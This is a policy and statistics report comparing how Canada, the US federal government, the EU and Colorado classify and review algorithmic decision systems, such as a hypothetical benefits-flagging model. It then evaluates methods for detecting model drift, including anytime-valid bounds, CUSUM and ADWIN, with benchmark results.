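The questionnaire also grew, from 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. Some wording now refers to possible harm instead of expected harm. Departments used to state what effects a decision "will likely" have on people's rights, but the 2025 text uses "could have" and "may be". A new question covers the effect on people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks, which for the benefits agency means the effect of a wrong refusal.

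### How much reversibility counts

The questionnaire has one question on reversibility and one on how long the effects could last. Each has four possible answers, which for reversibility range from "Reversible" to "Irreversible". The official guide lists maximum points only for whole areas, not for individual questions. In an assessment made with an older version, the mildest answer to each question earned one point. If each step up adds one more, the two questions are worth at most 8 of the 169 points, or just under 5%. Even at twice that, they would make up less than a tenth of the total.

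On the same assumption, changing both answers from the mildest to the most severe adds six points, or 3.6 percentage points. That would move a system with 81 points from Level II to Level III, but one with 70 would stay at Level II even if its effects were permanent. In the older assessment, the department received four points for using personal information and another four for combining several data sources.

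The impact and decision areas together are worth 60 points. A system with the worst possible answers in both and no points elsewhere would score 36% and be placed at Level II, where software may make the final decision. A system with the maximum score in the other four areas and no points in these two would score 64% and be placed at Level III. Real systems will not be this lopsided. A system with the worst impact and decision scores needs only 27 of the other 109 points to reach Level III, which many would probably get, and 69 to reach Level IV.

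The underlying difficulty is that the questionnaire adds up causes for concern, whereas Powell's test multiplies the harm of an error by the reduction in its probability. As a result, secret algorithms and sensitive data can raise the score of a system with trivial effects, and a simple, well-understood model can keep down the score of one with severe effects. The level is still a rough guide to how many causes for concern a system has, but the answers to those two questions, which departments must publish with the results, are a better guide to whether its decisions can be undone.

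Missing knowledge also lowers the score. The official guide tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. A department that has never looked into what happens to refused claimants would therefore answer "Reversible". The rule makes some sense early in the design phase, when many details are open and a second assessment is still to come. But the first result guides what the department plans and whom it consults, and if nobody investigates before the second assessment, it will have the same gap.

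One remedy would be a rule that an "Irreversible" answer leads to Level III or IV regardless of the total score. The Secretariat's 2024 review proposed a rule of this type for extreme cases, listing uses that the government should avoid altogether, such as police action based only on a predicted crime score.

### What published assessments show

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* cover a model for clearing a backlog of old employment insurance claims that were waiting to be recalculated. The model predicted whether recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the department could close the cases where it predicted no change and prioritize the others. The model's raw score was 27, which placed it at Level II.

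Over half of the points, 14 of 27, came from questions about data. The department rated the effects as reversible and brief, and rated the effects on rights, health and income as "little to no impact". Each of these five ratings added one point. The department explained that the claims were old and no longer active. It estimated that if the model wrongly closed the file of someone who was owed money, that person would lose $300 in the median case and $900 on average.

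Some of these answers are debatable. The department could reopen a wrongly closed file, but a claimant who doesn't know that she was owed $900 has no reason to ask. The department also put the chance of a change at around 10% and the model's accuracy in identifying unchanged claims at 90%, though the accuracy figure didn't affect the score. If nine in ten recalculations changed nothing, a rule that closed every file would do about as well.

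In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a later assessment of another employment insurance system has a higher raw score, 30, but a lower level, Level I. This is probably because the Secretariat had added questions in between, which raised the maximum score. If the percentage bands were the same as today's, the earlier score of 27 could mean Level II only with a maximum below 108, and 30 could mean Level I only with a maximum above 115. Raw scores from different versions therefore cannot be compared directly. Because it was rated Level I, the second system needed no peer review.

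Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, interviewed two of the officials who run the tool. The officials set the points for a new question by judging how significant it is relative to the others. This is a reasonable way to start, but it does not test whether systems with high scores cause more harm than systems with low ones.

Departments score their own systems and do not have to involve the Secretariat. The officials told Kaye that the quality of the assessments varied but had improved. In the early years, IT departments often filled in the questionnaire, and one of the officials suggested that technical staff without a background in law or human rights might be poorly equipped to do so. Nearly half of the 22 assessments published by then came from the immigration department, so much of the experience with the tool was in one field.

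The published documents have been useful to people outside government. According to Kaye, the immigration department's assessments are the main public source of information on the systems that affect the clients of William Tao, an immigration lawyer who has criticised the process. The department released one assessment with an analysis of how a work-permit tool affected different groups. Lawyers learned from the analysis that travel history and country of origin influenced how the tool sorted applicants.

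One of the officials, Dawn Hall, described the score as a way to match the strictness of the requirements to the level of risk. An early paper on the design, *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, gives further reasons for using impact assessments: they inform decisions, help institutions comply with the law and can strengthen public confidence. They also provide evidence of due diligence, which may limit an institution's liability. A department can get that last benefit by completing the assessment, even if it leads to no change in the system.

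### Monitoring after launch

Drift affects the level much less than rights impact does. Departments state whether the algorithm will keep learning while in use, but even if the benefits agency's model never changes, it could get worse when Parliament changes the earnings limit. None of the risk questions in the 2025 text concerns how quickly the claimants, the law or the data are likely to change.

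The duty to monitor doesn't vary with the level either. The official guide lists testing and monitoring among the baseline requirements for all systems. Under the 2023 version, departments had to monitor outcomes "on a scheduled basis" to guard against unintentional results. The 2024 draft extends this monitoring to unfair results and compliance with human rights obligations. It also requires departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and staff overrides of the system, and to use these records to find and correct problems.

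Those records could reveal drift before the true outcomes of cases are known. If caseworkers at the benefits agency usually override one flag in five and the figure rises to two in five, something has probably changed. The signal is weaker at Levels I and II, where no caseworker has to look at each decision, and it disappears if caseworkers approve everything. Complaints can also miss problems, because people who give up after a refusal may not complain. The draft sets no interval between checks, no limit on how much results may worsen and no requirement to measure error rates separately for each group after launch.

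Departments must also review and update the impact assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new assessment after significant modifications. These triggers work well for changes a department makes itself, but they don't help with a change nobody has noticed unless a scheduled review happens to find it.

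The official guide suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle many cases, affect many people, operate in a fast-changing environment or are at Level III or IV. This is the closest the Canadian rules come to scaling review to drift, but it is advice, so each department still chooses its own interval.

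## The rules as written: category lists in the United States and the European Union

The US federal government and the European Union list the uses of AI that need extra review, instead of adding up points as Canada does. An agency therefore cannot lower its system's impact level by earning credit for privacy controls, and it doesn't have to guess how long a harm might last. But a list usually has only two levels, on or off, so a model that decides who gets a bus pass may face the same requirements as one that stops a person's only income.

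### The American test

Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, set the current rules for US federal agencies as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees them. The memorandum is usually known by its number, M-25-21. AI is "high-impact" under these rules if its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

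- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes;
- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, such as high-value property and classified information.

M-25-21 replaced a 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, and merged its separate classes for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one class with one set of required practices. This is simpler for a system that affects both rights and safety, such as one that allocates medical care. But some safeguards suit only one kind of harm. Appeals, for example, are useful to a claimant who has been refused but not to a driver at a faulty traffic signal, so the rules require them only "when appropriate".

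The memorandum also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, crime prediction, immigration risk assessments and federal hiring. One category covers decisions on federal benefits, including whether people remain eligible and whether they have committed fraud. The invented benefits agency's model would fall into this category if the agency were federal. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons.

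Whether a system counts as high-impact depends largely on the words "principal basis". A system can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. But Vought notes that AI can play a part in a listed activity without being a principal basis for the decision. The same flagging model might therefore be high-impact in one office and not in another. If caseworkers uphold 99 of every 100 flags, the flag is plainly a principal basis for the refusals. If they reassess each case from the documents and often disagree with the model, the agency could argue that it isn't. Canada's directive avoids this argument because it also covers systems that only make recommendations.

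The definition of "high-impact" does not mention reversibility. An agency may consider it when judging whether an effect is "significant", but a refusal that staff can correct in an afternoon is still high-impact if it affects access to a critical service.

### Seven minimum practices

For every high-impact use, an agency must:

1. test the system before launch in a way that reflects expected real-world results, if necessary by sending it test cases when the supplier withholds the code or data;
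2. complete an impact assessment;
3. monitor the system after launch for poor performance and harmful effects;
4. train and assess the staff who operate it;
5. provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
6. offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
7. give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate, and use what they say.

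The impact assessment must cover the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. Because the reviewer works for the agency that wants to launch the system, they may find it harder to object than the outside experts Canada requires from Level II up.

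The monitoring requirement describes drift quite well. Agencies must look for unforeseen circumstances and for changes in the system, its context or its data, which would include the laid-off delivery riders and the new earnings limit in the earlier examples. They must also look for effects that may break civil rights law. However, the memorandum sets neither an interval between checks nor a tolerance, and it does not explicitly require error rates for each group. It also requires testing and human review only "where feasible".

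Vought writes that risk management should be proportionate to the expected risk, so agencies can still do more for a system that threatens irreversible harm. He also allows for cases where human review would make things worse. For example, an automatic safety mechanism may have to act to prevent an injury before anyone could approve the action.

### Waivers and pilots

The Chief AI Officer can waive any of the seven practices for a particular system after assessing its risks and giving written reasons. A waiver is allowed only if the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical agency operations. The officer cannot delegate the decision, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must publish a summary.

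The first ground fits the theory, since review can do more harm than good when delay is dangerous. The second is more open to abuse because the agency judges its own needs. An agency with a large backlog might argue that human review would halt its work, although a backlog also makes each wrong refusal harder to repair.

Pilots are exempt if they are small and short, the Chief AI Officer approves them, people can opt in or out when possible, and the agency follows the minimum practices where practicable. Starting small follows the theory of option value by preserving the option to stop, but it doesn't protect the people in the pilot. If the invented agency tried its model on 5% of claims, 50 people a week would be exposed to it, and the trial's small size wouldn't help a claimant who lost her flat after a wrong refusal.

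Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the practices, and they must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. The memorandum, which AGORA reproduces in plain text as *Memo 25-21* (2025), also requires Chief AI Officers to keep a central record of high-impact uses. The rules do not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the seven practices.

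### The European list

The European Union's AI Act covers companies as well as public bodies. It distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system (or has it developed) and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A firm that sold the flagging model would be the provider, and the benefits agency would be the deployer.

A system can be "high-risk" in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a lift or a medical device, or be such a product itself. Otherwise it must appear in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, includes the whole annex:

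| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components for road traffic, water or electricity |
| Education | Admissions, marking, detecting cheating |
| Employment | Filtering job applications, promotion, dismissal |
| Essential services and benefits | Eligibility for public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, emergency calls |
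| Law enforcement | Assessing the risk of reoffending, judging evidence |
| Migration and borders | Examining visa and asylum applications |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges apply the law, influencing votes |

The entry on benefits covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim payments, so it would include the hypothetical agency's model.

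A provider can exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of four conditions. The system may do a narrow procedural task, such as sorting claims by type of benefit. It may improve finished human work, for example by correcting the grammar of a decision letter. It may look for unusual patterns in past decisions without replacing proper human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating a claimant's documents.

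A system that profiles people gets no exemption. Profiling means automatically processing a person's data to evaluate aspects of their life, such as their finances. The flagging model scores claimants in roughly this way, so the agency probably could not avoid the rules by describing its flags as preparatory work.

Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, but they must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. In 2025, the European Commission proposed abolishing this registration. According to the law firm Cooley, the European Parliament and the Council rejected this and simplified the procedure instead. Their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. Registration gives outsiders a chance to notice when a provider has exempted a system that in practice decides cases.

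### Reversibility in Article 7 and in HUDERIA

The Commission can add uses to Annex III within the eight areas if they pose at least as much risk as those already listed. Article 7 gives it 11 criteria, including how many people the system might harm, whether those people can avoid it, and how easily anyone can correct or reverse the outcome.

Under the reversibility criterion, the Commission must not treat an outcome as easy to correct or reverse if it harms someone's health, safety or fundamental rights. A wrong refusal corrected the same afternoon therefore counts the same as one that ended in an eviction, provided both harmed a fundamental right. This rule stops anyone from dismissing a violation because an appeal exists, but it also means the criterion can't help the Commission rank harms to rights.

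Article 7 affects only what goes on the list. Once a system is listed, the reversibility of its decisions does not raise or lower its level.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a non-binding method, HUDERIA, described earlier, in which assessors rate reversibility directly. An assessor could give the refusal corrected in an afternoon a much lower rating than the refusal that led to the eviction. But the assessor would need information that a category list does not require, such as what happened to claimants after earlier refusals.

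### Human oversight and the rights assessment

All high-risk systems under the AI Act must meet the same basic requirements, but some of these vary with the risk. Under Article 14, human oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

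The EU AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but Article 14 sets no minimum for how many mistakes they must find. A caseworker who has a training certificate and can stop the system could therefore meet much of the oversight requirements without catching any errors.

When a system identifies someone from biometric data at a distance, the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before the deployer acts on it. Police, migration and asylum authorities may be exempt if the law considers the requirement disproportionate, even though a mistaken match could lead to an arrest.

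For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider checks its own system against the requirements before launch, without an outside assessor. Providers of biometric systems, the eighth area, can do the same if they have applied the relevant technical standards. The EU requires less on this point than Canada does at Level II.

Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, which the deployer must complete before first using certain systems. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that filters job applicants does not have to do one. The assessment must describe:

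- how, how long and how often the deployer will use the system;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect and what could harm them;
- how human oversight will work;
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The deployer must send the results of the assessment to the national authority that supervises the market. The assessment has no separate question about reversibility, though an honest description of possible harm should cover it. The deployer must update the assessment if it thinks something in it has changed, but this does little to catch drift that nobody has noticed.

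### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. This monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and the provider must have a written plan for it. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a risk under the Act.

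The agency, as deployer, learns of appeals and corrected refusals, but the provider may supply the same model to several agencies. If the hypothetical agency investigates 450 refusals a year, about two a week concern group B. A provider serving six such agencies could pool about 13 of these cases a week and notice a change much sooner. The agencies would have to share their results, however, and the Act requires them to inform the provider only "where relevant".

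Comparing error rates between groups also requires knowing who belongs to which group. Only providers of high-risk systems used to have a limited permission to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council extended it to deployers, who can use such data where strictly necessary and with safeguards. An agency that could not previously check its refusals by ethnicity may now be able to do so.

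The Act contains most of the rules needed to trigger action when a system's performance declines. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, keep its performance consistent throughout its life and act immediately if they have reason to think it no longer complies. But the Act does not specify how far accuracy may fall before providers must act, or how often they must measure it. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. The original Act called for a binding template by February 2026.

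Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents once they have established a link to the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after they learn of the incident, 10 days if someone has died and two days for a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem.

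Serious incidents also include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. If the model began to flag eligible people in group B twice as often, this might count as unlawful discrimination and therefore as an incident. A single refusal letter would not reveal it, because someone would first have to measure the rise in errors. For slow failures, the usefulness of the reporting deadline therefore depends on the monitoring.

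### Why the European Union postponed the duties

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for systems in Annex III and a year later for those in regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Cooley points out that companies would have had to prove compliance without finished benchmarks.

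That is a good reason to postpone a test, but people remain exposed to the systems in the meantime. The delay can also last much longer than 16 months. Suppose a benefits agency launched its model in September 2026. Under the old dates, the high-risk rules would have applied from the start. Under the new dates, the model counts as an existing system, and the agency has until August 2030 to comply unless it significantly changes the design after the rules begin to apply.

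Private companies may never have to make an existing system comply with the high-risk rules. The rules will apply to a credit-scoring model that a lender launches in November 2027 only if the model's design later changes significantly. Drift is not a change in design, so the rules would still not apply if the economy changed and the model became less accurate for one group. This exemption protects companies from having to rebuild working systems, but it also gives them a reason to keep old models that they ought to replace.

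The two articles on monitoring and incident reports are in a different chapter, which the regulation did not postpone. But they refer to high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems were postponed, so the articles seem to have little effect before December 2027.

### Colorado drops yearly assessments

Colorado passed the first comprehensive US state law on high-risk AI in 2024, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. The law, since repealed and replaced, would have required companies using such systems to manage their risks and assess their impact. Companies would have had to complete an impact assessment when they started using a system, every year after that, and within 90 days of a substantial modification, according to Liu (2026) in *Fairness Drift*.

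Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The law applies when a system "materially influences" an important decision. It covers education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services (DLA Piper, 2026).

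Colorado's scaled-back AI law no longer requires impact assessments. Organisations must instead tell people before using a covered AI system. After an adverse decision, they must explain in plain language what role the system played, according to Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The person affected can ask for more information, correct wrong data and request a meaningful human review.

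Lathrop GPM reports that businesses had criticised the 2024 act for its broad duties on risk management and impact assessment. After a federal lawsuit against the act, the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer while the new law was pending. Lowenstein Sandler notes that a Trump administration order challenging state AI laws complicated matters further. The case for the change has some merit beyond cost, because a human review can get an applicant her loan or job, while a company that assesses itself can produce a reassuring document every year without helping anyone.

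The case for keeping assessments is that individuals cannot see a pattern of errors across groups. In the invented agency's table, the model wrongly flags 32 people in group A and 24 in group B each week. Suppose caseworkers follow the flags and a fifth of those people ask for a review. The agency then receives about six justified requests a week from group A and five from group B, which looks fair. Only someone who divides the errors by the number of eligible people in each group will find that group B's error rate is three times as high. No claimant has the data to do this, and the new law does not require the organisation to do it in a yearly assessment.

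The new law still gives suppliers and users a financial reason to look for discrimination, because it voids contract clauses in which one party agrees to cover another party's liability for that party's own discriminatory use of these systems (Holland & Knight, 2026). Until 2030, however, the attorney general must, under certain conditions, give organisations 60 days to correct a violation before taking action, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. A correction helps future applicants but may come too late for someone who has already lost a home.

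Human review and impact assessments detect different failures, so one is a poor substitute for the other. The stronger objection to the 2024 act is that a yearly assessment is slow, because a harmful change would last six months on average before the next assessment.

### Which events lead to a new review

Rules can require a new review on a set date, after a change to the system, after an incident or when measured performance declines. Liu compared several laws and found that they tie reviews to the calendar or to changes in the system. New York City, for example, requires a yearly bias audit of hiring algorithms. In the EU, certificates from outside assessors last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for regulated products, but most Annex III systems do not need a certificate.

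None of the laws Liu compared requires a review when the market changes, although such changes can affect fairness. In the southern suburbs of Cook County, Illinois, the tax assessor valued cheap homes too highly compared with expensive ones. Prices of cheaper homes then rose faster while the valuations stayed fixed, and the disparity shrank by nearly a fifth. This drift made the valuations fairer, but a fall in the prices of cheaper homes could have made them less fair, and neither change would have counted as a modification.

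M-25-21 defines a significant modification somewhat more broadly than the EU does. Its definition includes updates to the conditions or context in which an agency uses AI, if they make earlier evaluations misleading. A new earnings limit might qualify. The EU's definition covers changes to the system itself that the provider did not plan in its original assessment and that affect compliance or alter the system's purpose.

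If every modification requires a new review, a manufacturer may leave an outdated model in use to avoid months of paperwork for retraining it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses this with predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what effects they could have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A plan might allow a company to retrain an X-ray model on new images, provided the model still finds a stated share of tumours in every age group.

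The regulator does not inspect each new version, so the plan's effectiveness depends on its tests. Under a similar rule in the AI Act for systems that keep learning after launch, changes the provider planned in its initial assessment don't count as substantial modifications. But for most Annex III systems, the provider carries out that assessment itself, so no regulator approves the planned changes beforehand.

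A measured decline in performance would be the most direct trigger for reviewing a system that gets worse without being altered. M-25-21 comes close to this by requiring agencies to have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", but it lets each agency decide what that level is. A rule could require each organisation to choose and publish its own tolerance before launch, since a single figure for benefits, traffic lights and tumour detection would make little sense. Without a tolerance set in advance, staff have to decide whether a decline matters once it has already begun, when stopping the system is inconvenient.

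| Trigger | Where it applies | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Yearly in New York City and under Colorado's 2024 act; Canadian departments and US federal agencies choose their own interval | Harm between two reviews |
| Modification of the system | Canada, US federal agencies, the EU and Colorado's 2024 act; the FDA can approve planned changes beforehand | Changes in people, markets or data while the model stays the same |
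| Incident | The EU, with reports due within 2, 10 or 15 days | Many small errors that nobody connects |
| Measured decline | US federal agencies must plan to stop a poorly performing system, and EU providers must correct one that no longer complies; neither rule sets a tolerance | Errors that nobody measures, or whose labels arrive late |

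## Statistical methods for detecting drift, and how they perform in tests

A published tolerance helps only if the agency can tell a real decline from chance. Suppose investigators at the invented benefits agency check 20 of the model's decisions each week and usually find two errors. One week they find four. The model may have got worse, but chance alone would produce four or more errors in about 13% of weeks. The agency needs a rule for when the evidence is strong enough to raise an alarm.

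Any such rule can raise a false alarm when there is no harmful change, or detect a real one too late. The false alarm rate is the chance of the first error, and the detection delay is the time between the start of a harmful change and the alarm. With the same data, requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm lowers the false alarm rate but lengthens the delay. To improve both, the agency has to collect more labels or make better use of the ones it has.

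### Why weekly significance tests raise false alarms

An ordinary significance test keeps the false alarm rate at a chosen level, such as 5%, for a single run. If an agency runs a separate 5% test on each week's new data and nothing changes, it has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of at least one false alarm in the first year. If it instead tests all the data since launch each week, the tests overlap and the risk grows more slowly, but it still grows with every check.

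Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, used simulated data to test an ordinary lower bound on an average, set to be wrong at most 10% of the time. The bound stayed within that limit when they computed it once per data set. When they recomputed it as data arrived and counted a data set as a failure if the bound was wrong at any point, the failure rate soon passed 10%.

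One fix is to divide the permitted 5% among the checks. If the first check gets half of it, the second a quarter and so on, the tenth gets about 0.005%, and only very strong evidence would trigger an alarm at that point. A more even division helps, but Podkopaev and Ramdas still got wider margins with it than with a bound designed for continuous use.

Such a bound is "anytime-valid", meaning that the chance it is ever wrong stays below the chosen level. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that the model's error rate is at most 10%. She starts with £1. Each error among the checked decisions doubles her money, and each correct decision multiplies it by 8/9. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the game is fair, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. If the rate is lower, the odds are against her. In either case, her chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20.

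The agency can therefore check her balance after every case and raise an alarm if it reaches £20, and the chance of a false alarm over the system's whole life will be at most 5%. If the true error rate is 20%, her balance typically reaches £20 after about 70 cases.

This protection slows detection somewhat. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) found that an anytime-valid monitor took about 20% longer to detect changes than repeated ordinary testing. But on borderline changes, the ordinary tests produced a definite diagnosis in 63% of runs, split almost evenly between the two possibilities.

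### Comparing errors since launch with errors before it

Podkopaev and Ramdas use anytime-valid bounds in a method that later authors call supervised risk monitoring. It has four steps:

1. Before launch, measure the model's error rate on labelled cases that it was not trained on, and compute an upper bound on the true rate.
2. Choose a tolerance.
3. After launch, update an anytime-valid lower bound on the average error rate since launch as labels arrive.
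4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound since launch exceeds the upper bound before launch plus the tolerance.

The two bounds share the permitted false alarm rate. If the agency accepts 5% in total, it can give each bound δ = 0.025. The simplest upper bound adds this margin to the error rate measured on n labelled cases:

baseline margin = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

In the earlier table, the agency's model was wrong on 9.6% of claims. If the agency measured that rate before launch and set a tolerance of two points, the lower bound would have to pass these levels:

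| Labelled cases before launch | Baseline margin | Level that triggers an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.1 points | 17.7% |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 15.9% |
| 5,000 | 1.9 points | 13.5% |
| 20,000 | 1.0 point | 12.6% |

With only 500 labelled cases, the average error rate could nearly double with almost no chance of an alarm. A tolerance of two points matters little when the margin adds another six. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, although formulas that account for how much the errors vary can also narrow it. Podkopaev and Ramdas used this approach to get a margin of about 2.5 points from 1,000 cases in one simulation.

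The method allows the drift to take any form. It requires only that the measure of error have a fixed minimum and maximum, that the cases be independent of one another, and that the labelled cases be representative. In one test, a model that had learned to read handwritten digits received digits that were blurred, crossed by zigzag lines or shifted to one side. With a tolerance of ten points, only the shifted digits consistently triggered an alarm. They look the least damaged to a person, but they increased the model's errors much more than the other changes did.

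Its main weakness is that it averages over the whole period since launch, so the longer a system has performed well, the longer a decline takes to show. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 20%. With a baseline margin of 1.9 points and a tolerance of two points, the average has to pass 13.9%, which takes another 32 weeks. If the jump came after five weeks, it would take four weeks, and after 100 weeks it would take 64. The lower bound would take even longer to pass 13.9%, because it lies below the average.

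The agency can avoid this by starting a new test every week and raising an alarm when any of them finds a decline, but this weakens the guarantee against false alarms. According to a result that Podkopaev and Ramdas cite, if each test has a false alarm rate of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ periods. At a rate of 5%, that is only 20 weeks. To guarantee an average of ten years, each test would need a rate of about 0.2%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another method that compares an estimate built forwards from launch with one built backwards from the present. Its expected delay is shorter for larger rises in the error rate.

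### Running sums and adaptive windows

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is an older way to stop good weeks from hiding bad ones. Each week the agency adds the errors it found to a running total and subtracts an allowance. If the total would fall below zero, the agency sets it to zero:

new total = max(0, old total + errors − allowance).

Suppose the agency checks 20 decisions a week. Each week it subtracts three from the number of errors it finds and adds the result to a running total, which can't fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches five. At the normal error rate of 10%, it finds two errors in an average week, so the total keeps returning to zero. If the rate doubles, it finds four on average, and the total climbs by about one a week. The alarm then comes after about five weeks on average, whether the model had run normally for five weeks or for 100. If the rate stays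 at 10%, a false alarm occurs about once every six years.

These figures assume that the agency knows the normal error rate. An estimate from 500 labelled cases can easily be off by two percentage points, and if the true rate were 12%, a false alarm would come about every 16 months. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) presents a chart designed for this situation. The chart keeps re-estimating the model's normal performance from past data and adjusts the alarm limit to match.

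Another widely used method, ADWIN (short for "adaptive windowing"), keeps a window of recent results and compares its older part with its newer part. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN reports a change and discards the older results. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, compared it with CUSUM on an artificial stream of cases in which the right answers changed gradually. They repeated the test with three models supplying the errors:

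| Model | Method | Cases between false alarms | Delay in cases | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, a simple probability model | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| | CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% |
| Decision tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| | CUSUM | 70,801 | 975 | 40% |
| Decision tree that adapts to change | ADWIN | 4,365 | 405 | 30% |
| | CUSUM | 28,891 | 841 | 30% |

ADWIN detected drift faster every time, but it raised false alarms roughly seven to ten times as often. The false alarm rate also depended on the underlying model. With a third method, DDM, false alarms were 238,456 cases apart using naive Bayes but only 1,408 cases apart using the ordinary decision tree.

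The delays are measured in labelled cases, which makes them look short. A bank that handles a million payments and learns within minutes whether each one went through can label 518 cases almost at once. The benefits agency, which labels 20 cases a week, would need 26 weeks to label 518 and nearly three years to label 2,858.

Iovine and colleagues tested ten methods on 16 data sets and found that no method was best on every measure and that gradual drift was harder to detect than sudden drift. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 methods on seven real data sets with artificial changes added, and also found gradual drift harder to detect.

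The two studies disagree about Page-Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM. Iovine and colleagues gave it a competitive overall score because it raised few false alarms. Cerqueira and colleagues ranked it among the worst in nearly every scenario, even after tuning. Published rankings are therefore a poor basis for choosing a method. An agency would learn more by adding an artificial change, such as a new earnings limit, to its own past claims and counting how many weeks each method takes to detect it.

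Such a trial should also delay the labels, because in both benchmarks they arrived immediately. When Oda delayed them by 1,000 cases, the time to detect a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes rose from 1,300 cases to 2,300. A delay of 2,000 cases raised it to 3,300.

### Tests on inputs alone

The agency can check for drift without waiting for labels by comparing this week's claims with older ones. For a single field, such as monthly earnings, a standard test measures how much the two distributions differ. For many fields at once, the agency can train a second model to tell old claims from new ones. If that model does better than guessing, the claims have changed.

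Tests that use only the inputs are fast but miss some forms of drift. In the benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues, an input-only method ranked first out of 14 when input fields were suddenly swapped. When the correct answers changed and the inputs stayed the same, its average rank was 13.1. In Oda's tests, an input-only method detected a change in the inputs within 1,000 cases but missed every change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes.

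Input tests also flag harmless changes, and running many tests adds more false alarms. An agency that tests 40 fields each week at a 5% false alarm rate should expect two false alarms a week. Dolin and colleagues therefore test separately for changes in the data and declines in performance. When they find a change in the data, they test performance to see whether the change matters.

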